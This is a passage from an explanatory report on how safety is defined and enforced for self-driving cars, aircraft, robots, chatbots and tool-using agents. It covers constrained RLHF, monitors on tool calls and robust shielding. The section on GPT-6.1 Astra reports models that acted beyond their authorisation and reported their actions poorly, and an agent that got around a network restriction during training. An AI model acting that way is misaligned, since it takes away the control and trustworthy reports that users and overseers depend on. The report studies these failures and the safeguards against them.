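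Jang also compared how often automated vehicles struck others and were struck in the more severe rear-end crashes. For every 100 crashes in which another vehicle struck the automated one from behind, there were about 12 in which the automated vehicle struck another. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal. A definition based on responsibility requires this kind of evidence. A car that often brakes abruptly could produce the same ratio by getting hit more often, but Jang found no sign of this in how the vehicles were moving at impact.

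Liability insurance claims also take responsibility into account. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to recent cars with driver assistance.

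The evidence is therefore strong that these cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same streets, but it is weaker for deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not yet driven far enough to report fatal crashes separately. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles on these streets, an equally dangerous fleet would still have a 7% chance of driving 271 million miles without one.

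A crash rate also measures past performance. A regulator can use it to assess earlier versions of the software, but it cannot prevent the current version from running a red light.

### What regulators require

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. There are two versions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). One binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU, and the other is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to adopt. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month. However, the United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the binding version, which fails only if more than a fifth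 of them do.

The rules require an automated car to avoid collisions, obey traffic law, and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer has to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an authority reviews, instead of passing a fixed set of tests. A British proposal for the accompanying guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would let manufacturers explain what a careful driver is in different ways, such as with a model of a reference driver or a description of good behaviour. A manufacturer could therefore use RSS, formal traffic rules and crash statistics in the same safety case.

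Crash statistics alone would not be enough to meet this standard, because they compare the car with an average that includes drunk and tired drivers. Suppose careful drivers crash half as often as average ones. Waymo's overall crash rate in the IIHS study, 68% below average, would then be 36% below the rate for careful drivers, but its San Francisco rate, 35% below average, would be 30% above it.

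The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, plans one that would test specific driving skills. The planned rule's entry on the Office of Management and Budget website calls for objective, practicable and repeatable tests. A more recent proposal, described in Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), deals mainly with lamps and with controls that a driverless car does not need.

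### A simple controller in reserve

Unlike a car, which can usually stop when in trouble, an aircraft has to keep flying. Aviation engineers therefore use run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified controller can take over from a complex one that they cannot verify. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes this arrangement for aircraft.

A monitor repeatedly asks whether the simple controller could still keep the aircraft safe if it took over at the next check. As long as the answer is yes, the learned controller can do what it likes. Suppose the danger is the ground, the aircraft is descending at rate $w$, and the backup controller needs $\delta$ seconds to react before it pulls up with acceleration $a$. The monitor must hand over before the height falls below

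$$h_{\min} = w\,\delta + \frac{w^2}{2a}.$$

For a fast jet with $w = 100$ m/s, $\delta = 0.5$ s and $a = 40$ m/s², this is 175 m. A monitor that checks ten times a second needs another 10 m to cover the descent between checks.

The engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the learned controller, which they can retrain without repeating the proof. The safety filters described earlier make the smallest correction that keeps the system within a limit, whereas this design temporarily replaces the learned controller, so it also needs a rule for handing control back. If the monitor returned control as soon as the aircraft was above 175 m, the two controllers might alternate several times a second. A temporal rule such as "only after five seconds of level flight" prevents this.

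The US Air Force has used the same principle in F-16 fighters since 2014 to protect human pilots. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system predicts a recovery manoeuvre, compares it with a terrain map, and takes control only when the pilot has almost no time left to act.

### Proving what a collision-avoidance network advises

Sometimes engineers can verify the learned component itself. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers stored the advisories in a table of more than two gigabytes, then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in about three megabytes. A network can give wrong advice in situations that fall between the table entries it learned from, so testing it on those entries is not enough.

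*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program for verifying such networks. Each network has 300 internal units that output $\max(0,x)$, so each unit is either off or passes its input on unchanged. Once it is fixed which units are on, the network is a linear function, and checking a property is an ordinary problem in linear arithmetic. There are $2^{300}$ possible patterns of on and off units, far too many to try, but the program checks both cases for a unit only where it has to.

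One of their properties concerns another aircraft directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the drone. They proved that all 42 networks they tested never advise "clear of conflict" in this situation. The proof covers every combination of inputs in that range, which test flights could not do.

The proof covers one piece of advice at one moment. It does not show that a drone that follows the advice will avoid hitting the other aircraft, because that depends on the whole sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move.

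### Landing on Mars with a limited chance of failure

A limit on the probability of failure suits a spacecraft landing on another planet, where nobody can predict the winds and terrain exactly. Requiring that it never land on a rock would exclude every interesting site, and an average over many landings is of little use when the mission lands only once. *Chance-constrained dynamic programming with application to risk-aware robotic space exploration* (Ono et al., 2015) therefore limits the probability of failure.

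In practice they limit the expected number of failures and apply a penalty $\lambda$ to each one. The program searches for the value of $\lambda$ at which the best plan just meets the limit.

Suppose a lander can aim for one of three sites.

| Site | Scientific value | Chance of failure | Best when $\lambda$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crater rim | 10 | 3% | below 100 |
| Old riverbed | 8 | 1% | between 100 and 333 |
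| Flat plain | 5 | 0.1% | above 333 |

If the mission allows a 1% chance of failure, any failure penalty between 100 and 333 makes the riverbed the best choice. Limiting the expected number of failures adds no unnecessary caution here, because a lander can touch down on a rock at most once.

Ono and colleagues tested the method in simulated landings on Mars and the Moon. The Mars simulations used real terrain data and four million states at each time step. This was feasible because the planners had a good model of the physics and could express the rest as probabilities.

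### Keeping a robot arm away from people

Factories traditionally separated robots from people with fences. The International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in 2025, and brought in rules for shared workspaces that it had previously published as a technical specification. Under one of the permitted methods, speed and separation monitoring, the robot must keep at least this distance from a person while it moves:

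$$S = v_h(T_r+T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z.$$

The first term is the distance the person can walk at speed $v_h$ during the system's reaction time $T_r$ and the robot's stopping time $T_s$. The next two are the distances the robot moves before and during braking. $C$ allows for a hand that reaches in before the sensor detects it, and $Z$ for measurement errors. If the system does not measure the person's speed, it assumes 1.6 m/s.

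Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s towards a person, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly to a stop in another 0.3 seconds, and $C$ and $Z$ add up to 0.3 m. The required distance is 1.19 m, of which 0.64 m is for the person's walking. At half the speed, with the same braking, it is 0.79 m. The formula therefore gives a maximum speed for every distance. In the terms used earlier, it is a limit that must hold almost surely at each step:

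$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[S(v_{r,t}) - d_t \le 0\big] = 1 \quad\text{whenever the robot moves},$$

where $d_t$ is the current distance. A learned policy can propose any speed, and a safety filter of the kind used for the robot and the wall reduces it where necessary.

In the earlier example, a person walking towards the robot could leave it with no permitted action. The separation rule avoids this because it applies only "whenever the robot moves", so a robot that stands still always complies, even if the person walks right up to it. As in RSS, the machine is responsible only for its own movement.

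Stopping is not a safe fallback for every robot. A mobile robot with a heavy load needs more room to brake on a wet floor, and a humanoid that cuts its motors falls over, possibly onto someone nearby. These robots need a verified way to come to rest, much as an aircraft needs a backup controller.

### What a field needs before formal rules work

Formal rules work best where the field already has a written rulebook, sensors can detect the events the rules mention, and engineers have a usable model of what can happen next.

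| Field | Written rules | Observable events | Usable model | Suitable definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot arm | ISO 10218 | distances and speeds | measured stopping distances | limit at every step |
| Aircraft near the ground | flight rules and standards | height, position and speed | well-tested flight dynamics | limit at every step, with a backup controller |
| Planetary landing | mission requirements | only partly, during descent | good physics, probabilities for wind and terrain | chance constraint |
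| Road traffic | highway code, vague in places | positions, but not intentions | limits on braking, but poor for people | temporal rules and distances, checked against crash rates |
| Robot in a home | few detailed ones | often not | poor | limits on speed and force, with average cost for the rest |

Without a rulebook, an engineer can still write a formula, but nobody outside the project has agreed to it. Even a single paragraph of law can mix conditions that a monitor can observe with conditions that it cannot. The German rule on distance also forbids the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason. A monitor can detect hard braking from sensor data, but it cannot read off whether the reason was compelling.

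RSS and shields can both use a crude model without probabilities. RSS needs only limits on how hard cars brake and accelerate. A home robot lacks even a crude model, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a toddler, a dog and a loose rug might interact.

### When rules conflict or a driver must break one

The strongest objection to formal traffic rules is that good drivers sometimes break them. A driver crosses a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, or edges over the stop line at a red light to let an ambulance through. If a designer joins all the rules with "and", no action satisfies the formula in such a situation, so a shield has no action it can permit. The car then stops where it is, which may be the worst place to stop.

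A car that correctly waits at a red light in front of an ambulance breaks no distance rule and does not raise the crash rate, but it can still delay the ambulance. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation has told developers to stop their vehicles from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances.

The usual reply is to rank the rules. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes earlier work on the overtaking rules of Queensland, in Australia, that planned to settle exceptions and conflicts by setting priorities. Censi and colleagues (2019) developed the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. If $u_k(\tau)$ measures how badly a trajectory $\tau$ breaks the rule in rank $k$, then in a fully ranked list $\tau$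 is better than $\tau'$ if

$$u_k(\tau) < u_k(\tau') \quad\text{at the first } k \text{ where they differ.}$$

Suppose the car at the red light can stay put and delay the ambulance by 40 seconds, move two metres over the line and delay it by 3 seconds, or drive onto a pavement where people are standing and not delay it at all. If the rules, from highest to lowest priority, are "do not endanger people", "make way for ambulances" and "stay behind the line", the car moves over the line. If the last two are swapped, it stays put. Ranking the rules resolves the conflict, but someone has to choose the order. Censi and colleagues let a designer leave some pairs of rules unranked where there is no agreement.

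Under a strict ranking, no gain on a lower rule can make up for even the smallest loss on a higher one. If staying parked has a one-in-a-billion chance of hurting someone and driving has a two-in-a-billion chance, the car will never drive. The designer can avoid this by counting every risk below a fixed threshold as zero. But setting the threshold means deciding which risks are tolerable, which Guide 51 leaves to society's current values.

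The designers of the F-16 system faced the same choice and ranked avoiding collisions third. The system first had to avoid doing harm, such as pulling up into another aircraft. Second, it had to avoid impeding the pilot, because pilots would have switched off a system that interfered too often.

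## Which definitions suit language models and software agents?

Formal rules need a written rulebook and events that a program can detect. Software agents often have both, but chatbots usually don't. A software agent is a language model that can act through programs called tools, for example to send a message, change a file or issue a refund. Each tool call has a name and a list of inputs, so another program can check it. A chatbot produces only text, and there is no agreed formula for identifying a harmful answer.

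Language models and software agents both fit the model of repeated choice. The state is the user's prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Most training methods simplify this to a single step, in which the model receives a prompt $x$, writes a complete answer $y$ and gets a reward for it.

### Separate scores for help and harm

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that score highly. This single score has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful but less safe than a refusal.

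In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harm separately. They trained a reward model $R(x,y)$ on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model $C(x,y)$ on the harm rankings and on labels marking each answer safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The cost is meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

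Their original goal was to keep the cost at or below zero for every answer to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning methods cannot easily guarantee this, they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le -d,$$

where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. This is a constrained MDP with one step, and they solved it with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier.

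"Safe RLHF" started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the test prompts. After three rounds of training, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the answers harmful, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. Part of the gain may come from better data, because from the second round on, researchers attacked the model and added the prompts that exposed its weaknesses to the training data. The paper also compared its Lagrange multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the multiplier.

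### What a limit on average harm allows

The costs in Safe RLHF can be negative, unlike a count of collisions, so very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If 90% of answers score −2 and 10% score 10, the average is −0.8, and the chatbot meets a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is harmful.

Developers also have to estimate the average from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a test for this, in a method called HC-RLHF. They train the chatbot on some of the prompts and measure its costs on $m$ others. If $\bar C$ is the mean of these costs and $s$ their standard deviation, the chatbot passes only if

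$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the limit and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, about 1.65 for 95% confidence and a large sample. Suppose the mean is −0.3, the standard deviation is 5 and the limit is 0. With 1,000 prompts the left-hand side is about −0.04 and the chatbot passes. With 500 it is about 0.07, so the program returns no chatbot and the developer can keep the old one. The 95% is the confidence that the average cost is within the limit. It does not mean that 95% of answers are harmless.

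Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replaced the average with a comparison of whole distributions. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of the chatbot's answers do not exceed, and $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ the same for the chatbot before this training. Their method, RAD, requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\{0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\}\,dq \ge \kappa.$$

The designer chooses the weights $w$. Equal weights target the average cost, and weights on the highest costs alone target CVaR.

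The formula counts improvements but leaves out deterioration. Suppose the weights are equal and $\kappa$ is 10. If costs fall by 20 over the lower three quarters of the distribution and rise by 30 in the worst quarter, the integral is 15, so the chatbot passes even though its worst answers have become worse. RAD guarantees a lower risk by the chosen measure only if any such deterioration is small enough. The deterioration typically shrinks towards zero during training.

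In tests on a model with about 3 billion parameters, 55% of answers were safe before this training and 93% were safe after Safe RLHF. With RAD, the share was 92% using equal weights and 97% using CVaR weights. The CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost, because it concentrates on the worst answers. The cost model that judged these answers had also supplied the training signal. On HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, another language model compared the answers. It rated the CVaR version better than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and worse on 24.9%, with ties on the rest. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the advantage over Safe RLHF is uncertain.

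CVaR can also apply to the reward, which extends the performance-variance definition to chatbots. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) credits Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) with a version of RLHF that maximises the average reward over the lowest-scoring share of answers. If the reward measures only helpfulness, however, those answers will include polite refusals but not clear instructions for a crime.

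### A limit on every answer

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, returned to the goal that Dai and colleagues had relaxed. Their program, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a cost budget and includes what remains of it in the state, like the charge left in an electric van. Without retraining the chatbot, it samples several continuations as the chatbot writes and favours helpful ones that stay within the budget. If it can measure the cost only at the end, a small network predicts whether an unfinished answer will stay within the budget.

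They prove that an optimal policy, if one with finite cost exists, keeps to the budget almost surely. The working program samples a limited number of continuations and may rely on predictions, so it can miss the optimal policy. It kept 91.04% of answers within the budget with Alpaca-7B, and all of them with Beaver-7B-v3, a chatbot that had already gone through Safe RLHF.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the chatbot writes. Such methods help developers who cannot afford to retrain a model, but they depend on the harm score as much as Safe RLHF does. In InferenceGuard's tests, "safe" meant a total of at most 10 on a learned cost model.

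### How reliable is the harm score?

Dai and colleagues report that a cost model trained on data from all three rounds agreed with the crowdworkers' safety labels on 85.83% of test answers. When picking the more harmful of two answers, it agreed with them 70.44% of the time. The crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety 66.53% of the time. These figures are from 2023, and newer scoring models may do better, but a model trained on people's labels also learns from their disagreements.

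A scorer with 86% accuracy gives mostly false alarms when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 25 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the scorer is right on 86% of both kinds. It flags 21 or 22 harmful answers and misses the other three or four. It also flags about 136 harmless answers, so only about one flag in seven is correct. A strict limit based on this score would push the chatbot to refuse many harmless requests and still allow some harmful answers.

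More labels would reduce some of these errors, but others arise because the harm an answer can do depends on who is asking. The same answer about the maximum dose of a painkiller is useful to a nurse and dangerous to someone planning an overdose. A cost model whose only inputs are the prompt and the answer often cannot distinguish between the two users.

### Rules for tool calls

Suppose a company lets an agent read private files and send email, but wants no message to go outside the company once the agent has read a private file. In linear temporal logic the rule is

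$$\mathsf{G}\big(\text{read private} \to \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{send outside}\big).$$

A monitor automaton needs three states for this rule: "nothing private read", "private file read" and "violated". A filter can block any call that would lead to the "violated" state. A list of permitted tools could not express the rule, because the rule depends on the order of calls.

The check is exact only for the events in the formula. Someone has to label files as private and addresses as outside. The rule also blocks harmless replies to customers once the agent has opened a private file, because the monitor records that the agent read the file but not whether a reply contains anything from it.

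*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a language for rules that a program enforces while the agent runs. Each rule names a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, the program can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, require the user's confirmation. The program can also stop the agent, run a different action or have the language model reconsider its plan.

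Wang and colleagues tested the rules on an agent for household robots. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 78.57% of the dangerous instructions in a category, such as those involving breaking or dropping things, but with rules it carried out none in any of the ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one completed task in 13. The rules were written from descriptions of the risks in the test collection, so the result shows that rules can stop known hazards but gives little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

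A second test used an agent that writes and runs code. It planned to run a program in response to 422 of 750 risky requests, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Of the other 89, 58 were in two categories where the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. Another 22 concerned side channels, through which a program can leak information indirectly, for example by how long it takes to run. Although it is easy to check whether an agent is about to run code, working out what the code will reveal can be as hard as judging an answer.

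### Enforcing order and finishing the work

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the order of tool calls. One rule for a shop's customer service agent requires it to confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order, and to open only orders that belong to that customer. Before a proposed call runs, a program called Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and uses a logic solver to check whether the longer record breaks a rule. If it does, the language model has to generate a different call.

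The tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks with simulated customers. In another 17 tasks in each field, the customer tried to get the agent to break the rules. The table gives the retail results. DynaGuard, one of the alternatives, uses a second language model to judge each call against a policy written in English.

| Agent | Guard | Ordinary tasks with a violation | Ordinary tasks completed within the rules | Attacks that succeeded |
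|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 62.3% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 22.9% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 15.9% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 0% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 7.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 0% | 80.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | none | 8.1% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 0% | 73.6% | 0% |

Agent-C has zero violations by design because it blocks any call that breaks one of its rules. The two stronger models, both from 2025, broke few rules with ordinary retail customers, but each had a violation in nearly a third of the airline tasks. Even with the policy in their instructions, the models' good behaviour in one setting was a poor predictor of their behaviour in another.

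The column for completed tasks excludes any task that the agent finished by breaking a rule, so the guard may reduce the total number of finished tasks even though the column shows no loss. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 76.5% of retail tasks within the rules and broke a rule in 7.0%. If it finished all of those too, its total would be 83.5%, so Agent-C reduced the total by at most three percentage points. The same calculation for the airline tasks allows a loss of up to 28 points, though a company may not want work that an agent can finish only by breaking its rules. With Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, Agent-C completed fewer tasks within the rules (35.8%) than AgentSpec (38.7%). Agent-C also took 44% longer than an agent without a guard.

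If the model cannot produce a permitted call after several attempts, Agent-C returns an error and does nothing. Most software agents can stop like this, but an aircraft cannot. Stopping can still cause harm if, for example, an agent has cancelled a customer's old flight but not yet booked the new one. The designer can prevent this with another rule about order, such as requiring the agent to reserve the new seat before cancelling the old flight.

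### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a task

Staying within operational limits is still a problem for the most capable agents, as a recent decision by OpenAI shows. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company dropped the model's planned October release after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on how it reported its actions to users.

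Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Scoring the model only on finished tasks would reward that persistence whether or not the user had authorised each step, which is the usual reason for keeping a limit separate from the reward. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes a related problem in an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes attacked targets outside its stated scope in simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

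Neither Rai nor Digital Trends gives failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so the case does not show how often the model overstepped. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that a different model caused an incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot.

A filter can enforce a scope written as a list of tools, accounts and addresses, but users rarely write one. The request "Sort out my travel for next week" may or may not authorise the agent to cancel a hotel booking, and a check on tool calls cannot determine which unless the user or the developer has decided beforehand. Requiring confirmation before any cancellation or payment avoids this problem, but the agent then interrupts the user more often.

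The same method can catch some false reports about finished work. If an agent claims to have run a test, a program can look for the test in the log of tool calls. A human reader or another learned model must judge whether a summary that lists every call correctly still misleads the user, just as they must judge whether advice is harmful.

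## What happens when the model, the sensors or the specification is wrong?

Every guarantee described so far assumes something about how the environment behaves, what the sensors report and which events count as harm. If one of these assumptions is false, the proof may still be valid, but it no longer applies to the machine. The definition of safety partly determines how much damage the error does and whether anyone notices.

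### The same wrong probability under each definition

Suppose the warehouse robot's fast route crosses a busy corridor, and a probabilistic filter allows the crossing because its model estimates the chance of a crash at 0.001. Over 100 independent crossings, the chance of at least one crash would be 9.5%. If the true chance per crossing is 0.01, the chance of at least one crash rises to 63%.

| Measure of the fast route | Model: 0.001 | Truth: 0.01 |
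|---|---|---|
| Average return | 104.89 | 58.9 |
| Variance | 26,086 | 258,510 |
| Value at risk, 95% | 110 | 110 |
| Average of worst 5% | 7.8 | −912 |
| Expected crashes per run | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Obeys "never crash" | no | no |

Value at risk does not change, because even the true crash rate is too low to affect it. The other numerical measures change a lot, but an owner who computes them from the model sees only the first column. A shield that enforces the rule "never crash" blocks the crossing in both cases, because the rule depends on whether a crash is possible. Such a shield fails when the model omits a possible event, like the slippery square missing from the model of the warehouse floor.

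### Planning for a set of models

A robust MDP replaces each transition probability with a set of possible values. The planner assumes that an opponent picks the values from this set, and looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\; J(\pi,P).$$

The worst-case return is computed as if any possible crash will happen, while a robust MDP uses the highest crash probability consistent with the evidence.

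Suppose a simulated robot has crashed once in 1,000 runs on the fast route. A standard 95% confidence interval for the crash probability is about 0.00003 to 0.00556. At the upper end, the fast route earns about 82 on average, so the robust planner takes the slow route, which always earns 100. After 10 crashes in 10,000 runs, the upper end falls to about 0.00184 and the fast route averages at least 100.6, so the planner switches. If the true crash probability is 0.001, the robot earns 4.89 less per run on average by taking the slow route before the switch. Collecting enough evidence to switch involves ten crashes, which is a good reason to do it in a simulator.

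Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a less pessimistic approach, modelled on engineers' safety margins, which compares each choice with the best one available under each possible model. Suppose the crash probability lies between 0 and 0.003. At 0.003, the fast route would average 94.7, which is 5.3 less than the slow route, so the robust planner rejects it. If crashes never happen, the slow route would average 10 less than the fast one. A planner that minimises the largest shortfall therefore takes the fast route.

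### Robust Shielding

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built shields from robust MDPs. They use a simulator to sample every action in every state and put an interval around each transition probability, so that all the intervals are correct with 95% confidence. The shield then needs an upper bound on the lowest violation probability the agent can ensure. The exact value satisfies

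$$\beta(x)=\min_a\;\max_{P\in\mathcal P(x,a)}\;\sum_{x'}P(x')\,\beta(x'),$$

where $x$ combines the physical state with the monitor's state, and $\beta$ is 1 once the monitor reaches "violated".

The agent also has a budget, the probability of violation it is still allowed. At each step it assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the average of these budgets under the least favourable probabilities must not exceed the current budget. In Heck and colleagues' example of a coin toss between two buildings, an agent with a budget of 0.5 could assign 1 to the east building and 0 to the west before the toss. The shield would then have a record of the plan for the building that the run does not visit, a record that Heck and colleagues' shields lacked.

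Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, with the same 95% confidence, every policy the shield permits stays within the violation limit in the true environment. Under further conditions, the best permitted policy approaches the best safe policy as the data improve. The proof assumes that events are labelled correctly. The method also needs either a list of the possible transitions or the smallest probability that any of them can have, which Brázdil and colleagues' algorithm also needs.

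They tested the method on six simulated tasks with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Their robust shields met the required level of safety. Shields based on a single best estimate of each probability often fell short of it with small and moderate samples, although their agents often earned high returns. The robust shields reduced the agent's return when data were scarce, and in one version of Pacman the intervals were at first too wide to build any shield. With more samples, returns came close to those under a shield that used the true model.

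The method needs many samples. For a 15-by-15 grid with five actions, 20,000 samples per state-action pair come to 22.5 million simulated steps. The tests are also a weak check on strict limits, since each evaluation used 15 episodes. A policy that broke its rule on 5% of runs would have a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation. For a task that requires 99% safety, the assurance therefore comes mainly from the proof.

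### RECREG

Robust Shielding learns its model before the agent starts training. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) also allows the agent to learn the model, or an estimate of the risk, as it acts. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to avoid violations. The shield executes the task policy's action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below an allowance $\epsilon_t$. The allowances sum to at most the limit for the run.

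Goodall and Belardinelli's method has three modes. With a known model, the guarantee holds from the first step of training if the backup policy is safe enough at the start. With a learned model, the guarantee starts once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. Without a model, the agent estimates the risk directly, and they prove only that the policy becomes safe in the limit. They also assume that any danger shows up within a fixed number of steps $H$, as when a car that is too close to stop soon hits the obstacle.

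Each table entry gives the average return and the share of runs without a violation. Media Streaming penalises the agent for refilling a data buffer quickly, but the buffer must not run empty.

| Task and required share | Known model | Learned model | No model | No safety method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming, 96% | −21.4, 95.1% | −22.9, 98.5% | −21.7, 96.1% | −0.02, 0% |
| Bridge Crossing, 95% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 99.8% | 1.00, 99.8% | 0.30, 36.8% |
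| Mini Pacman, 99% | 0.995, 99.7% | 0.063, 98.4% | 0.912, 89.4% | 0.989, 39.6% |

Caution barely reduces return on Bridge Crossing. On Mini Pacman, the learned-model mode gets 94% less return than the known-model mode and still falls slightly short of the required safety. The mode without a model keeps most of the return but has violations in more than ten times the permitted share of runs.

The theorem for learned models does not contradict this result, because it requires a number of visits to each state and action that grows in proportion to

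$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S|\,\log\frac{|S||A|}{\delta},$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the permitted error, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the probability of failure. Mini Pacman has 8,124 states and a horizon of 20. With an error of 0.0001, the first two factors alone come to more than 300 trillion.

Goodall and Belardinelli also combined the method with a neural network that predicts the environment. On a navigation task from Safety Gym, this version reduced the violation rate from 0.056 to 0.005 but also reduced the return from 22.2 to 17.3. Their proofs extend to this version only if the network's predictions are accurate enough.

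### When the detector misses a pedestrian

A more accurate model of the environment does not help if the labels are wrong. Suppose a delivery robot must slow down whenever a pedestrian is near. Its shield can enforce this only for pedestrians that the detector reports, so the rule for the street needs two premises:

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{present}\to\text{reported})\;\land\;\mathsf{G}(\text{reported}\to\text{slow})\;\Rightarrow\;\mathsf{G}(\text{present}\to\text{slow}).$$

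A proof can establish that the controller obeys its formula, but safety also depends on detecting people, which relies on the camera, the lighting and a learned detector. If the detector misses one person in 1,000 and the robot passes 50 people a day, the detector will miss about five people in 100 days, even though the controller obeys its formula.

Checking more often helps little if a detector makes the same mistake in every image, as it may with a person in a dark coat at dusk. If it instead missed people in 10% of images at random, the chance of missing the same person in ten images in a row would be one in ten billion. A safety margin can absorb a distance reading that is half a metre too high, but it doesn't help when the detector misses a person, because there is no distance reading to correct.

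An average-cost limit fails in proportion to the error. If a sensor registers only half of all collisions, a limit of 0.01 recorded collisions per run permits 0.02 real ones. At the warehouse robot's original crash probability of 0.001, recording half the crashes as normal runs would raise the measured CVaR from 7.8 to 58.9. Learning can make the error worse, because an agent that isn't penalized for collisions in the sensor's blind spot doesn't learn to avoid them there.

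A brief error can have lasting effects under a temporal rule. If noise on the radio resembles a clearance signal, the monitor for the aisle rule moves to "cleared" and stays there for the rest of the run. Under a per-step speed limit, a false reading affects the filter only while it lasts, although a single wrong action may be enough to cause an accident.

### What system-level safety engineering adds

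The chapter *Safety* in Carnegie Mellon's online textbook on machine learning in production argues that software can't be unsafe by itself, because harm arises when it interacts with its surroundings. It advises engineers to treat every learned model as an unreliable component and to design the rest of the system accordingly. In an example the chapter takes from Nancy Leveson, thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst but make the explosion worse if it does. A tank with thinner walls and a relief valve can be safer.

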